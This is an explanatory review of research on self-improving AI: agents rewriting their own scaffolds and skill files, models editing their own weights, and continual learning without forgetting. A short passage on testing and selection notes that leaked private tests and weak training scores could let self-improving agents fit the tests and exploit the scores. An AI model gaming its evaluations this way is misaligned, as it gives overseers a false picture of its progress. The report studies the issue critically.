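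| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, which had done well on the first two tasks, brought no improvement to the third. This is good evidence that a system can learn something about improving agents that also applies to new tasks.

Much of what the meta agents learned resembles good laboratory practice. They wrote code to track scores over time and kept notes on what had worked. In one note, they described an earlier paper reviewer as accurate but too harsh and another as better balanced, and proposed combining the two. They later noted that a change had gone too far and produced a reviewer that accepted 94% of papers.

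The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The starting graders scored zero, again because of the format of their answers, while choosing among the four grades at random would score about 0.25. Some of the gain therefore came from noticing and fixing a simple fault. The original meta agent rarely fixed it in 50 rounds, so it was a very weak baseline. Grading mathematics and reviewing papers also both involve judging a document against criteria, so they are more alike than, say, robot control and reviewing papers.

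When the system started from a good human-designed grader, it improved much less. After 200 rounds, the score on the test problems had risen from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

Another comparison roughly shows how much time the better meta agent saved. When the original hyperagent could also edit its meta agent, it reached 0.610 on mathematics grading after 200 rounds. Hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 under the same conditions, which was not significantly different. With experience, the system therefore needed only 50 rounds to reach a score it could reach from scratch in 200 or fewer. But gaining that experience had taken 100 rounds. A single new task would take 150 rounds in total, compared with at most 200 from scratch, so most of the saving would come from reusing the meta agent on many more tasks.

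### Rewriting written instructions

An agent can also improve its instructions without changing its code. Developers often store an agent's procedures in text files called skills. A skill file might explain how to extract figures from a financial report and check that they add up. Several systems rewrite these files after failures, and two projects from 2026 also rewrite the instructions for how to rewrite them.

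*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast loop and a slow loop. In each round of the fast loop, the system edits the skill file in response to the worst failure in a batch of training tasks. It does this in five stages, each with its own instruction file: diagnosing the failure, looking up relevant earlier attempts, deciding how many edits to try, proposing them and making them. Every two rounds, the slow loop rewrites all five instruction files based on how much the recent edits raised the score.

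The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks each version completed. OfficeQA contains questions about office documents, SealQA requires web search, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text.

| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill file | 31.78 | 29.17 | 92.31 |
| Human-written skill file | 36.09 | 29.41 | 90.38 |
| Fast loop only | 48.94 | 37.21 | 92.31 |
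| Both loops | 55.32 | 45.26 | 94.23 |

On these figures, the slow loop added 6.4 points on OfficeQA, 8.1 on SealQA and 1.9 on ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rewriting of the improvement instructions, which they describe as the only difference between the last two versions. But they also say that the version with only the fast loop made just one edit per round and could not borrow ideas from other lines of development. Some of the gain may come from removing those limits.

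The results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. The full system scored 48.94% on OfficeQA when run for six rounds instead of five, the same as the fast loop alone. Removing only the stage that decides how many edits to try cut the score to 35.58%, well below that of the version that lacked this stage and several other features. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test set of 52 tasks, and if so, the gain there is a single task. It is therefore unclear whether the slow loop helps by close to the amounts in the table.

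MetaSkill-Evolve develops each set of improvement instructions together with a particular skill file, so it has to learn how to improve afresh for each kind of task. The system in *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead refines one general procedure for improving skill files first, then uses it on many different tasks.

The procedure is itself a set of files that an agent follows. The agent looks through earlier attempts, finds out why the current skill file fails, and writes one or two new versions. For each version, it has to predict what will improve and state what result would prove the prediction wrong. A second AI agent, which can't see the first one's reasoning, can reject a version that makes no real change. The first agent then picks a version to continue from.

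To refine the procedure, the agent applies the same steps to the procedure's own files. It scores each version of the procedure by the average amount by which it improves skill files on several practice tasks:

gain = score with the improved skill file − score with the original skill file

In one case, the original procedure had twice accepted a new skill file for exporting a 3D scene, even though the same fault remained. The second file had scored no better than the one before it. The agent added a rule that it may choose a tied version only if the record shows progress on the fault that version was meant to fix. The average gain on the practice tasks rose from 0.55 to 0.83. In the main test, the new rule led the agent to choose 54% of tied versions, compared with 83% under the original procedure.

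That test covered 83 tasks in eight fields, all with the same language model:

| Source of the skill files | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| People | 56.4% |
| Original improvement procedure | 55.9% |
| Refined improvement procedure | 60.7% |

Improving the skill files with the original procedure added 10.4 points, and refining the procedure added another 4.8. This measures the second level more cleanly than the MetaSkill-Evolve comparison does, because only the procedure differed.

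The 4.8-point gain varied widely by field. With the refined procedure, the completion rate rose by 24 points in mathematics and 22 in media production, but fell slightly in cybersecurity, natural science and industrial systems. The 14 tasks in mathematics and media account for about four-fifths of the net gain. The 3D-scene exercise used for practice closely resembles one of the test tasks and may be the same task, so the test may not be fully independent.

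Refining the procedure used about as many tokens as improving 11 skill files. Spread over 83 skill files, this added less than 15% to the tokens needed for each. The refined procedure is also easy to share, since another agent only needs a copy of the files. Tao and colleagues measured how good the skill files became within a limit of four new versions per task, but not how much sooner the refined procedure reaches a given standard, which would test faster learning directly.

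### What testing and selection can miss

A system that tries many versions and keeps the one that scores best will tend to overestimate its progress. Suppose it makes 100 agents, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 100 tasks. If luck affects each agent separately, the best one will score about 62%. Its expected score on a second test with new tasks would be 50%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved more on the Polyglot tasks that guided its search than on the benchmark as a whole. Its score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which consists mostly of other tasks. The gain was about a third smaller on the full benchmark, so most of the improvement carried over to the wider set.

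Another possible cause, besides luck, is that the system has adapted to the particular tests it sees. The Darwin Gödel Machine's self-improvement prompt for SWE-bench included the private tests for a task the agent had attempted. The agent could not see them while it worked on the task, and the instructions were to make general improvements, but the next version could still fit those tests. In *Hyperagents*, the system never had access to the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that this prevents direct leaks but doesn't stop agents from exploiting weaknesses in the training scores.

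More rounds can make the final result worse. In MetaSkill-Evolve, increasing the rounds from 6 to 24 lowered the score on OfficeQA from 48.94% to 39.84%. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the longer runs updated the improvement instructions less often. Overfitting to the validation tasks could also have contributed.

People also still control how these systems choose what to keep. In the main experiments, hyperagents could not edit the tests, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing which earlier versions to build on. In a preliminary experiment, they could rewrite that rule. The rules they found beat random choice but not the best human-designed ones, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*.

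The fixed language model sets another limit. A better scaffold can help a model use abilities it already has, for instance by having it check its work or keep notes, but it can't change the weights learned in training. In Skill∞, switching the language model to GPT-5.6 Luna raised the completion rate from 60.7% to 66.5%, a larger gain than the one from refining the improvement procedure.

All these systems also need tasks that a computer can score automatically and repeatedly. Programming meets this requirement much better than negotiation does, because a test suite can check an answer within minutes, while feedback on a negotiation depends on other people.

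## What happens when AI systems rewrite their own weights?

Language models have improved by writing their own training material, and one has raised its score on maths problems by editing its weights directly. Most of the gain from direct editing seems to come from helping models finish answers they could already work out. The clearest change in how a model learns came from SEAL, a 2025 system that trains a language model to prepare better training material for itself.

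A higher score after a change to the weights could mean that the model has gained a new skill, that it can now use a skill it already had, or that it has become better at learning.

### SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, developed SEAL at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It has an inner loop that updates the model and an outer loop that improves the instructions for the update:

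1. The model reads new material, such as a short factual passage.
2. It writes a "self-edit", which contains training text or settings such as the step size.
3. An ordinary training program uses the self-edit to update a copy of the model by gradient descent.
4. The updated copy takes a test on the material. In the factual version, it has to answer questions without seeing the passage.
5. The outer loop rewards self-edits that raised the score and trains the model to write more like them.

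The outer loop then discards the updated copy, along with any facts it learned. The model keeps only a better way of writing self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues first tried standard reinforcement-learning algorithms for this step, but training was unstable. They got better results by simply training the model on its successful self-edits.

For the factual test, they used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions. The model's self-edit was a list of facts that follow from the passage. The table shows how many questions it answered correctly after training on one passage at a time, or on 200 passages together:

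| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and text by the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and text by the model after SEAL's outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. In the single-passage test, restating its contents added about 6 points, and the outer loop, which taught the model to restate them better, added another 7. With 200 passages, the outer loop added only about 3 points. It had practised on single passages, though, so what it learned carried over to a different way of training. Longer self-edits also helped, but length alone doesn't explain the outer loop's gain. Zweiger and colleagues report that the loop improved results by a similar margin even when the original model was already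 instructed to write at length.

In the few-shot test, a model with about 1 billion weights had to solve visual puzzles from ARC, an earlier benchmark by Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few grids and what they turn into, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The model chose from a menu of ways to make more training examples from the given ones, such as rotating or reflecting the grids, rather than writing new examples itself. It also set the step size and the number of passes through the data.

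After practising on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 72.5% led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% when the model only saw the examples in its prompt. A setup designed by people scored 100%, but Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best setup. The same human-designed setup works for every puzzle, so the model may have learned one good setup instead of how to adapt to each puzzle.

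Testing a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train and test a whole model. The experiment on factual knowledge used two rounds of 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage. Testing all 500 self-edits in sequence would take about four to six hours, though separate processors could share the work. Rounds after the second brought diminishing returns.

Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model a stream of passages and updated it after each one. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, although it never collapsed completely. They had not added any protection against forgetting, and they suggest that the outer loop could penalise self-edits that damage earlier knowledge.

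SEAL stores new facts in the weights and also changes how the model learns, since the trained model learns more from the same passage. That meets the definition of learning to learn, within narrow limits. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that modifies the system, but SEAL's self-edits supply only data and settings to a fixed update procedure. The outer loop also needs a test for everything the model studies, and most documents don't come with questions and answers as SQuAD does.

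### Agents that revise a training recipe

SEAL adjusts a small part of training. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, gave AI agents at Amazon control over much more of it. The agents worked on the post-training of a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights. Post-training is the further training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. The agents were preparing the model for an NVIDIA competition in which models infer hidden rules from logic puzzles, such as the rule that turns one string of bits into another.

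In each round, eight identical agents start from the same training code, which people wrote and checked. One repeats the standard recipe to show how much results vary by chance. The other seven each explore a different kind of change, such as changing the mix of training data. They edit the code, run the training, fix failures and report their results. Another agent summarises the reports, and a "meta agent" rewrites the search policy, a document setting out what the next eight agents should try and avoid.

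The campaign ran for four rounds over several weeks, with no human intervention after the initial setup:

| Version | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Round 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Round 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Round 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Round 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score put the system eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry had 0.87.

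In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mainly on equation puzzles, where accuracy rose from about 65% to as much as 82%, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When an agent gave those puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent then told the agents in the next round to look for changes that might raise the leaderboard score while lowering the internal one.

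Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about how to search, and as more important than the final score. The correction was sensible, but people had given the meta agent fixed instructions that pointed towards it. These instructions made the leaderboard the final measure and directed the agent to use gaps between the two scores to judge how far to trust the internal one.

The system read the leaderboard after every round and used it to plan the next, so some of the improvement may be specific to that leaderboard, even though Shi and colleagues call the score held-out. The last gain, from 0.85 to 0.86, is also small, and the agents had found by round 2 that chance variation made small internal gains unreliable. There has been only one such campaign, with one base model and one benchmark. Shi and colleagues have since run the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion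 weights, but no human results exist for comparison.

The trained model became better at the puzzles, though nobody tested whether it had gained a new skill or could now use one it already had. The search policy changed how later agents tried to improve the model, but the agents did not otherwise learn. They kept no memory between rounds, and the improved Nemotron model did not run the next round.

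### GPT-6 Astra edits a small model

A program can also change a model's weights without training, by overwriting them directly. The difficulty is knowing which numbers to write. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post in which GPT-6 Astra changed a much smaller model's weights this way. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, cites a study by an MIT team, apparently this one, as a sign that AI systems could soon improve themselves by editing their own weights directly.

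*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports the study's results and examines the edit independently. The small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 873 million weights. It can write out its reasoning before it answers, but it usually repeats phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it reaches its token limit, so it rarely finishes an answer.

Astra could read and edit the weights in a Python session and run the small model 50 times, but it could not use gradients. It changed 131,072 weights, or about 0.015% of the total, in two of the model's 24 layers. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%.

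Syed worked out what the edit does. In each of the two layers, it changes a block of weights W according to

new W = W − 6uuᵀW

where u is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular pattern across many of its signals. The formula subtracts six times whatever the block contributes along u. A contribution of 1 therefore becomes −5, and everything else the block does stays the same. The block's contribution along u was 40–56% larger when the model was looping than when it finished normally, so the edit does act on something related to the loops.

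### How much of the gain was new skill?

Takehi and colleagues write that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out", and Syed's tests support this. When Syed switched off the written reasoning, the unedited model scored 41.0% on the same problems, which accounts for about 33 of the 40 points the model gained from Astra's edit. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different test settings. In Syed's own run, the edited model reached 55.7%, which would leave about 15 points unexplained.

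The rest of the gain appears to come from long reasoning that is no longer wasted. The edited model used a median of 23,000 tokens per answer, and scored only 6.7% when it had to finish within 4,096. With written reasoning switched off, it scored 37.2%, slightly below the unedited model, so the edit didn't make it better at answering directly. Syed thinks Astra's edit may also have improved how the model reasons. When the edited model finished its reasoning, it was right 77% of the time. But the problems it finishes are probably easier than the ones where it runs out of tokens, so this figure doesn't show whether its reasoning improved.

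Ordinary training can also stop the loops. Syed had the unedited model solve practice problems with its written reasoning switched off, kept its correct answers, and trained it to give those answers in reasoning mode. Changing 140 weights this way raised its score from 15.4% to 39.0% within a 4,096-token limit. Another run, which changed 1,398 weights, needed only 50 examples and about two minutes of training on one graphics chip. The model produced all the mathematics in these examples, so training could hardly have taught it much new.

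Syed found that adding the same three fixed lists of numbers to the model's internal activity at every step worked about as well as one of the trained edits. This does more than make the model stop sooner. In 94% of the answers that the trained model finished, the unedited model would also have stopped at that point had it got there, but it rarely did.

The tiny share of weights that Astra changed is also less remarkable than it sounds. When Syed trained about 140,000 randomly chosen weights, roughly as many as Astra edited, the score within 4,096 tokens rose to 43.4%. Training only 1,398 randomly chosen weights left the score near its original level.

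Astra's edit did add something that Syed's training did not. With the full 32,768 tokens, the model with Astra's edit scored 52.1% on Syed's stricter measure, which counts only finished answers, compared with about 46% for the trained edits. Adding a half-strength version of one trained edit to Astra's raised the score to 62.2% and halved the number of tokens per answer. The two edits fix different faults, since Astra's lets the model reason at length and the trained one helps it stop.

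The small model mostly recovered a latent skill. These tests gave no evidence that it became a faster learner, and Astra did not change itself.

### A model that edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, also from November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B the same kind of access to its own 27 billion weights. At the start of a session, the model receives its graded answers to 256 practice problems. It can then write Python code to read and change its weights, and request up to 20 runs of the edited or unedited model. The software blocks gradient training and some shortcuts, such as multiplying a whole block of weights by one number.

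The model can use a run to compare its internal activity on different answers. It can also have the edited and unedited versions solve the same problems with the same random seeds, which control the randomness in a model's word choice. The editing model keeps its original weights during the session, so a bad edit can't impair its reasoning.

In one session, the model first edited its late layers, but its tests showed that this made performance worse. It then compared 20 finished answers with 20 that had run out of tokens. It found the direction in which their internal activity differed at layer 8 and reduced that layer's contribution along this direction by 5%. On 490 new maths problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, which was only just statistically significant.

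Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. The software tests each proposed edit on practice problems that the model can't otherwise use, and the model then decides whether to submit it. In five of the first eight sessions under this rule, the model left its weights unchanged. It submitted edits in the other three, two of which clearly improved accuracy on the 490 problems, by 4.0 and 6.6 points. The best edit brought the score to 63.8%. It raised one setting, a bias term, by 0.5 in every layer of one type, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens.

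This gain also looks like the recovery of a latent skill. In one baseline test with the full limit of 16,384 tokens, the model got 61.7% of the practice problems right and ran out of tokens on 35.2%. Only about 3% of its answers were finished but wrong, so an edit could raise the score a good deal by getting it to finish more answers, without teaching it any mathematics. Endless repetition was a smaller part of the problem than in Qwen3.5-0.8B. On the 490 problems, only 5.6% of the unedited model's answers ended in a loop, so most of its failed answers were probably just too long.

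Each of the three submitted edits scored higher than the one before, so Fan and colleagues describe a model that keeps getting better. But every session began from the original weights, so the edit from session 8 replaced the earlier ones and did not build on them. If the sessions were independent and the edits varied in quality, three edits would score in rising order by chance one time in six.

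They also call self-rewriting a necessary step towards recursive self-improvement, but they leave sessions run by an edited model to future work. Each session behind the largest gains took only a few hours on one graphics chip. A short run of gradient training would be a useful comparison because it worked well on the smaller model.

### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model edited badly or the weights contained no fault that an edit could fix. Fan and colleagues therefore created a fault in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model by overwriting eight rows of one block of weights with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved no problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupted.

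The model first edited the earliest layers, which didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each block with the block's median. In one block in layer 30, the largest weight was 1,397 times the median, while no other block exceeded about 162 times. The model capped extreme values in that block and 19 others, and the damaged copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%. The undamaged model scored 58.5% on the same problems.

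The model diagnosed the damage better than it repaired it, because it also changed 19 blocks that didn't need changing. When Fan and colleagues applied only its change to the damaged block, accuracy reached 55.0%, 22 points higher than with all the changes. Even so, the repair also worked on six sets of image problems, although the model had tested it only on text. It raised accuracy on those problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy.

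The copy regained old skills but learned no new ones. The fault was also unusually easy to see, because the researchers needed extreme values to break the model, and these stand out in a simple scan. Noise less than a third as strong hardly affected the model's accuracy. A fault spread thinly over many weights would be harder to find.

### Why smaller models failed

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to three smaller models from the same family:

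| Model size | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | No edit | No edit |
| 4 billion | Solved nothing in its own tests, so it withdrew its edits | 0% before and after |
| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% before and after |
| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to 63.8% with its best edit | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

When the smallest model tried to edit itself, about 90% of its code failed, and it once wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model began by adding random noise to its weights. In 17 tests, its edited version solved nothing while the original solved 40–50% of the problems, yet it kept adding changes until the session ended. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it couldn't detect any loss of accuracy, and it submitted an edit that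 left it producing garbled text.

The largest model differed from the others mainly in its use of experiments. It took measurements before making edits and dropped changes that failed. This fits the results on scaffolds, where the best improvement procedures also relied on keeping track of evidence.

Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite its own weights emerges with scale. The pattern is plausible, but they report only one complete session per task for each smaller model. The largest model also had more attempts at editing itself. Its successful session under the original rules limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which made each test faster, while the smaller models had a limit of 16,384. In its one complete session at the higher limit, the largest model ran five comparisons and withdrew its edit.

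## Can one system gain many skills without losing old ones?

A neural network that learns one skill after another tends to lose the earlier ones, because it stores them all in the same weights. In 2026, researchers trained a language model on three skills in a row with little loss of the earlier ones, but training took about four times as long as usual. To learn hundreds of specialised skills, a system would have to repeat this process hundreds of times or store some skills outside its shared weights.

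### How two tasks compete for the same weights

Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the finding to experiments from 1989. A network with only two weights is enough to show it. Suppose its output is

output = w₁ × first input + w₂ × second input

In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1, and the right answer is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3. Both weights start at 0. Gradient descent on task A raises them equally until each is 1, which gives the right answer. Training on task B then changes only w₁, because the second input is 0, and raises it to 3. The network now gets task B right but answers 4 on task A.

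The network could have done both tasks. If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is −1, both answers are right, and training on the two tasks together would find these weights. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) makes the same point about larger networks. Those that forget when they learn two tasks in turn can typically do well on both when they learn them together. The paper therefore attributes the forgetting to the learning algorithm, which reduces the error on the current task and ignores everything else. If this is right, a system that can change its learning algorithm could in principle learn not to forget.

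Language models can also lose old skills when they learn new ones. According to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), further training can damage a model's reasoning, reading comprehension, specialist knowledge and ability to follow instructions. SEAL also gradually forgot earlier passages.

### Four remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight network, alternating between the tasks halves the remaining error on task A each round, until the weights reach 3 and −1. But developers have to keep the old data, and each new skill takes longer to train than the last. If each of 100 skills takes a day to learn alone, and each new one also requires replaying a tenth of the training for every earlier skill, the hundredth takes almost 11 days and the whole set takes 595 days instead of 100. Replaying all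 of the earlier training each time would raise the total to 5,050 days.

Another remedy protects the weights that matter most for old tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty for changing those weights. In the example, both weights matter equally for task A, so the penalty pulls each of them back towards 1. If this pull is as strong as the pull of task B, w₁ stops at 2. The network then answers 3 on task A and 2 on task B, so it has half forgotten task A and only half learned task B. Training on task B doesn't change w₂, so the network never reaches the solution that works for both tasks. This method needs no old data and little extra time, but it can make new skills harder to learn.

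Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each skill. The two-weight network would keep both weights at 1 and add 2 to w₁ only when it works on task B. It would forget nothing, because its original weights would stay the same. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the size of one adapter to that of a short iPhone video, but adds that adapters suit small updates better than large changes in skill. The system also needs a way to pick the right adapter for each job, and practice that improves one adapter doesn't improve the others.

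Finally, a system can keep notes instead of changing its weights. A language model can read the notes in its prompt, which in some models holds one to two million tokens, or search for them in a database. Saving a note is quick, but the model has to find and read it again whenever it needs the skill, just as Anderson's new driver has to recall each instruction before acting on it.

### Learning not to forget

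Irie and his co-authors tried to have an outer loop discover a learning algorithm that does not forget. Their network changes some of its own weights after each example it reads:

new weights = old weights + step size × (target − current output) × input pattern

The network produces the step size, the target and the pattern, so it runs its own update rule. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights, which encode that rule, so that the network does well on task A after learning A, and on both tasks after then learning B.

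Without the third goal, accuracy on the first task fell to about 20% after the networks learned the second, no better than guessing among five options. The better these networks became at learning new tasks, the more they forgot old ones. With the third goal, they retained the first task, and in one test, learning the second improved their performance on the first. A self-modifying learner that judges its changes only by how well it learns the next task could therefore make itself more forgetful.

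Irie and colleagues then compared methods on five tasks in a row, each introducing two of the ten handwritten digits. In the harder version of the test, the network has to identify which of the ten digits an image shows. In the easier version, it only has to identify whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Ten digits | First or second of pair |
|---|---|---|
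| Ordinary training with Adam | 19.7% | 55.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| GeMCL, an earlier meta-learning method | 79.0% | 63.8% |
| Irie and colleagues' method | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Training on all tasks together | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A network that remembered only the last two digits would score about 20% in the harder version, so elastic weight consolidation hardly helped there. The learned algorithm kept most of what it had learned, but these tasks are tiny. On a simplified sequence of five tasks with photographs, it scored 68.3% even with a pre-trained vision model, while methods designed by people had scored 84–87% on the full, harder sequence. Its accuracy on old tasks also declined gradually as Irie and colleagues added new ones.

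### Updating parts of a model at different speeds

Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) changes the structure of the network instead, using a chain of blocks that each update their weights on their own schedule. A fast block might change after every short stretch of text, and a slow one only after many. When new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold the old information, and training can pass it back. Neuroscientists describe a similar division in the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly.

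The researchers adapted two Llama 3 models to this design, which they call Hope, and tested them on sorting texts into categories that arrive in stages. The three tests covered 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of banking question, and 70 kinds of Wikipedia article. On all three, Hope was more accurate than the other methods, including elastic weight consolidation and putting examples in the prompt. However, learning 150 categories is very different from learning 150 skills, because every category uses the same ability to sort short texts. Gabe Goodhart, who leads IBM's open AI architecture, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results do not resolve the problem of forgetting.

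### Three skills in a row

The strongest recent result on separate skills comes from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026). Developers usually teach a language model a skill by training it to copy expert answers word for word. In self-distillation, the same model serves as both teacher and student:

1. The teacher receives a question together with an expert's answer to it. The student receives only the question.
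2. The student writes its own answer.
3. Training moves the student's probability for each word towards the teacher's.

On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of problems alone and 100% with an expert's answer in its prompt, so the prompted model could serve as a teacher for the unprompted one. The teacher's wording is also close to the student's, so the student's weights need to change less. By a standard measure of difference, the teacher was 0.68 units from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy the experts.

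Shenfeld and his co-authors trained a model with 7 billion weights on tool use, chemistry questions and medical reasoning, one after another. With ordinary training, the model lost much of each skill as soon as it moved on to the next. With self-distillation, it kept its earlier skills at roughly the same level. In the abstract, they describe this as learning "without performance regression", which is slightly too strong, because they acknowledge under limitations that some loss of earlier abilities remains.

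The method also works for teaching facts. After training on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary training. On questions that required it to use the facts indirectly, the figures were 98% and 80%.

Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary training and about four times the wall-clock time. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that it can still save time overall, because restoring forgotten skills takes another round of training. The method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. A model with 3 billion weights did worse than with ordinary training, while one with 14 billion did seven points better. The method also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first, so it may suit new skills that resemble what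 the model already does.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines how related methods fail in models that reason before answering. Its experiments cover mathematics rather than sequences of skills, so they do not contradict the three-skill result, but they are a reason not to assume that the result holds for every kind of model.

### How well do agents learn from experience?

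An agent with fixed weights can still accumulate experience in its prompt or notes. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names. An agent that works out the naming system early needs fewer searches later, but the names change halfway through.

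A strong model may do well without learning anything, so the benchmark compares each system with a version of itself that starts every problem afresh:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best system in the study did about that well:

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
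|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which saves and retrieves short memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| A notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

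Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. That was true of most of the systems they tried, but Mem0 matched the whole history on gain with the same model, and the difference between the top two is well within the margin of error.

Agents often kept wrong early beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Some also lost the benefit of earlier experience when conditions changed, so keeping the weights fixed does not fully prevent forgetting. The study tested no method that updates weights, and newer models may do better.

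*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests newer models on longer assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. With one chance to revise each failed level after feedback, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Across all the systems, that second chance added a median of 5.3 points.

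These scores understate how well the agents do on individual assignments, because failing one level also forfeits every later level. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would finish about 24% of the tasks and pass about 46% of the levels, close to the real result. The scores also combine skill at the work with learning from earlier levels. The other benchmark's gain measure separates the two.

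### Does one skill help with another?

If learning one skill makes others easier, a system with many skills could learn the next one sooner. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested this in six fields. Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other fields, but improved at logic, simulation and reading tables mainly by practising those tasks. Training on a mixture of all six caused little apparent interference, but the paper leaves open whether this would hold with more fields.

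Other experiments did find interference. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics helped models with puzzles but made them worse at coding. Training on code improved most other skills in a model already tuned to follow instructions, but a base model, which lacked that tuning, began to give answers in formats that the scoring program could not read. Some apparent interference may therefore reflect a change in answer format rather than a lost skill.

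Whether one skill helps or hurts another can also depend on the order of training. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on mathematics before science raised the science score by 2.5 points compared with training on science alone, while training on mathematics afterwards lowered it by 12.9. Logic and puzzles again gained little from other fields, perhaps because the models had seen less of them in their original training. These small gains fit Hanson's argument that much of the content a skill requires is specific to that skill, and they resemble the weak transfer between dissimilar skills that psychologists find in people.

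An ability to learn can also transfer between subjects. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes models trained to use a teacher's comments over several attempts at mathematics problems. On programming problems, their first answers were no better than the original model's, but their answers improved more over the conversation. This improvement is closer to what a self-modifying learner needs than a higher score on a new task, though mathematics and programming are closely related.

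There is little evidence on whether the benefit grows with the number of skills. Irie and colleagues got better results overall when the outer loop used three sets of images instead of two, but the third set also gave it more data. None of these experiments measures whether a system needs less practice to learn its fiftieth skill than its fifth.

### Copying skills and merging them

A digital system can pass on a skill as quickly as it can copy a file. Once one copy has learned to read X-rays, every identical copy can load the same weights, adapter or notes, so only one has to do the learning.

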